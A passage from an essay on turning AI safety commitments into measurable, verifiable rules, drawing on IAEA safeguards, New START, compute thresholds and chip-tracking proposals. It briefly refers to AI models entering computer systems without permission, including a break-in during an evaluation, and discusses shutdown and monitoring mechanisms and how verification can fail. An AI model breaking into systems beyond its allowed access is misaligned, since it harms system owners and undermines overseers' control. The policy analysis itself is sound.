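The promises vary in quality. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, much as many already do. They will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company with weak arrangements could leave them unchanged and still comply. The commitment to shutdown mechanisms is better, because it covers training and internal use as well as released models, and an inspector could test it. But it sets no time limit for a shutdown. OpenAI announced its 35-second stop system on the same day,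 and the signatories could have discussed that figure.

Policymakers also committed to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. Anyone can check whether a government has opened one, but the text sets no deadline. All the signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise adds little for a developer in a country with no such standards.

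The companies' commitments may have more legal effect than the governments' because a false one could support a deception claim like California's against OpenAI. No court can easily order the six states to build the common evaluation framework they promised. Britain could apply some pressure, since Libnanews reports that it intends to make AI a top priority of its 2027 G20 presidency.

### How states make a promise measurable

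Arms control negotiators, like the people who write company frameworks, had to turn principles into measurable commitments. A state that promised not to divert nuclear material to weapons could deny breaking its promise until its first test explosion. The IAEA made the promise measurable by defining a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

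The agency turns the principle into a measurable objective by pairing the quantity with a deadline and sources of evidence. For separated plutonium, which is close to usable in a weapon, it aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month. Its evidence includes the operator's accounts, its own measurements, seals and cameras.

The central check is an inventory calculation:

> unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

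If a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and closes with 81 kg, then 9 kg are missing, slightly more than one significant quantity. But a large plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with an overall measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, which could hide a loss of that size. This is partly why the agency relies on the seals and cameras. An auditor who cannot explain 1% of a developer's computing time has much the same problem.

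Experts have disputed the 8 kg figure for decades. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, and in 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less and wanted the figure cut to 1 kg. The agency has kept it, and the safeguards still work better with a disputed figure than without one, because inspectors and states all measure against the same amount. An imperfect AI threshold could be useful in the same way if it did not go out of date too quickly.

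New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Its counting rules were simplified. A bomber counted as one warhead even though it could carry many more, because inspectors could count bombers far more easily than the weapons available to them. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads under covers, which let the host show the number the treaty required while keeping the warheads' design secret.

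The treaty's later years show the risk of depending on one source of evidence. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep within the limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, after the single five-year extension its terms allowed. By then, its precise limits had gone almost six years without on-site inspection. A company's framework can weaken in the same way if the company keeps publishing its thresholds after auditors stop checking them.

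### What could governments count for AI?

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make and which need buildings and electricity to run. Laws already set thresholds based on the number of computing operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations should face the strictest duties, and California's threshold is 10²⁶.

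An inspector can convert such a total into a number of chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With their servers and cooling, those chips would draw around 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

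The comparison with plutonium fails over time. Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the 29,000-chip model two years later with about 3,600 chips. A bomb, by contrast, still takes about as much plutonium as it did in the 1970s. A treaty limit on computing power would therefore have to fall every year to keep restricting models of the same performance, and it would apply to more and more ordinary businesses as it fell.

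| What to count | How to count it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory and customs records, site visits | Smuggled chips and chips sold before the agreement |
| Large training runs | Chip totals, electricity use, logs | Better methods reach the same ability with less computing |
| Agent runs | Developers' job records | No outward sign distinguishes dangerous work from ordinary work |
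| Capabilities | Common tests by national institutes | Results depend on the tools and the number of attempts |
| Incidents | Reports from developers and victims | Developers that look harder report more |

A limit on training would also miss some of the events that worried governments in 2026, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. A cap on incidents would target harm more directly, but it would punish the companies with the best monitoring. A duty to report incidents is more sensible. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The United States and China could agree on a similarly short list of facts to report about an AI incident, such as who developed the model, when it acted and whether anyone has stopped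 it.

### Proposals for verification

The main proposals differ in how much a suspicious government would have to trust the other side. Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten methods in 2024 and divided them into three groups. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data, need no cooperation. Others need access to chip factories, data centres or developers. The rest rely on the chips themselves to report, for instance, their location or how people are using them.

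Remote methods are the most realistic in the short term, because a government can start using them without an agreement. They can locate a large data centre but cannot show whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. Inspectors need information from inside the data centre to determine that.

In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to detect training runs that break the rules. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the record. Regulators would also track chips from the factory, so that developers could not hide any.

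Sampling works better here than in the earlier audit of 60 unmonitored runs among two million, because a forbidden run this large needs many chips. If 29,000 chips out of a million took part, inspectors who picked 102 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If better methods reduced the run to 3,600 chips, inspectors would need to pick about 830 for the same chance. But inspectors can't sample a chip that is missing from the list, and the records on the chips they do sample must be hard to forge.

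In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues propose combining security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that depend on people, including whistleblowers, so that a cheater would have to defeat them all. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have had no serious testing. Governments would have to let hostile experts attack the devices before relying on them.

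The political obstacles are at least as large. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, and China would hardly trust American monitoring features inside them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Inspectors from either country might also steal secrets. Under New START, covers hid the design of warheads but let inspectors count them, and nobody has yet shown that a comparable method works for a frontier training run.

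Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". That seems right for a treaty limiting how capable models may be. An agreement to report break-ins would require much less. It would need a definition of a break-in and a duty officer, but no inspection of chips, and the victim's own records would provide some verification.

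### How a treaty reaches a company

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how governments can turn a promise to one another into a duty for private firms. It requires each member state to apply its prohibitions to everyone on its territory and to pass criminal laws that enforce them. It also sets production thresholds for ordinary industry. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare this to its government, and above 200 tonnes it may receive international inspectors.

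An AI agreement could work in the same way, with a different document for each part of the job. An invented treaty clause might read:

> Each party shall require every developer in its territory to warn the owner of any computer system, in any country, that one of the developer's AI models enters without permission. The developer shall give the warning within 72 hours of discovering the entry. Each party shall publish the number of warnings, and the number that were late, every six months.

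National law would then make the duty enforceable through a regulator and a fine. The company's framework would name the person who sends the warning, the monitors that detect a break-in and the log that an auditor checks. In the Medicare case, Australia could have held the United States to the treaty, and the United States could have penalised OpenAI. Neither a framework nor a Californian law gives a foreign government that right.

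Company documents can supply detail that diplomats lack. American chemical manufacturers advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and took part in trial inspections, which helped show how inspectors could check a plant without exposing its trade secrets. In AI, the September appeal refers to "capability thresholds", a term that developers' frameworks made familiar. The signatories of the Paris Call plan a common framework "building on existing frameworks". The signatories would still need their own technical staff, because without them a government could only adopt a company's threshold and could not tell whether it was too high. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber range shows that a government body can build a better test than many developers have published.

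### Do company frameworks prepare the way for treaties or delay them?

People who think developers' frameworks prepare the way for international agreements can point to the sequence from voluntary frameworks, through the Seoul commitments, to European and American laws that made frameworks compulsory. Governments learned which terms were useful and which clauses companies could accept. Without that experience, negotiators in 2023 might have chosen a test like Cybench and been unable to replace it for years. Company practice also shows governments how hard a rule is to follow before they impose it. If OpenAI can stop a job in 35 seconds, its competitors will find it harder to argue in a negotiation that one minute is impossible.

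The sequence doesn't prove that the frameworks caused the laws. Governments might have acted sooner if companies had offered them nothing. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found some evidence for this in 2019, in survey experiments on environmental policy where voluntary industry programmes weakened support for government regulation. Voluntary AI commitments could have a similar effect, especially when politicians announce them alongside the companies' chief executives. Such commitments also let a government appear active while avoiding a difficult vote.

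The timetable supports this criticism to some extent. Two and a half years after Seoul, the signatories of the Paris Call were still promising to establish a common framework and had set no date for it. In the meantime, several developers had weakened their promises to pause. The US government rejected a global regulator in the same month it celebrated a voluntary accord with six companies.

Blaming only the companies would be unfair, because their leaders asked the Security Council for international standards, and the clearest opposition to a global regulator came from a government. But a company risks little by asking for a treaty that its own government has ruled out, and the request would be more convincing if the companies also lobbied for national laws with the same content. OpenAI did some of this when it asked California to require monitoring of models during evaluation.

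Whether a framework helps or delays government action probably depends on how precise it is. Governments can put a precise commitment into a law or a treaty annex with few changes, and negotiators could use published records of when the company met it to judge whether the rule works. If the framework is vague, a government has an excuse to wait and little to copy when it acts. Governments could reduce the risk of delay by attaching an expiry date to voluntary texts. For instance, the signatories of the Paris Call could agree that if they have no common definition of a serious incident by the end of Britain's G20 presidency, each government will put its own definition and reporting deadline to its parliament.
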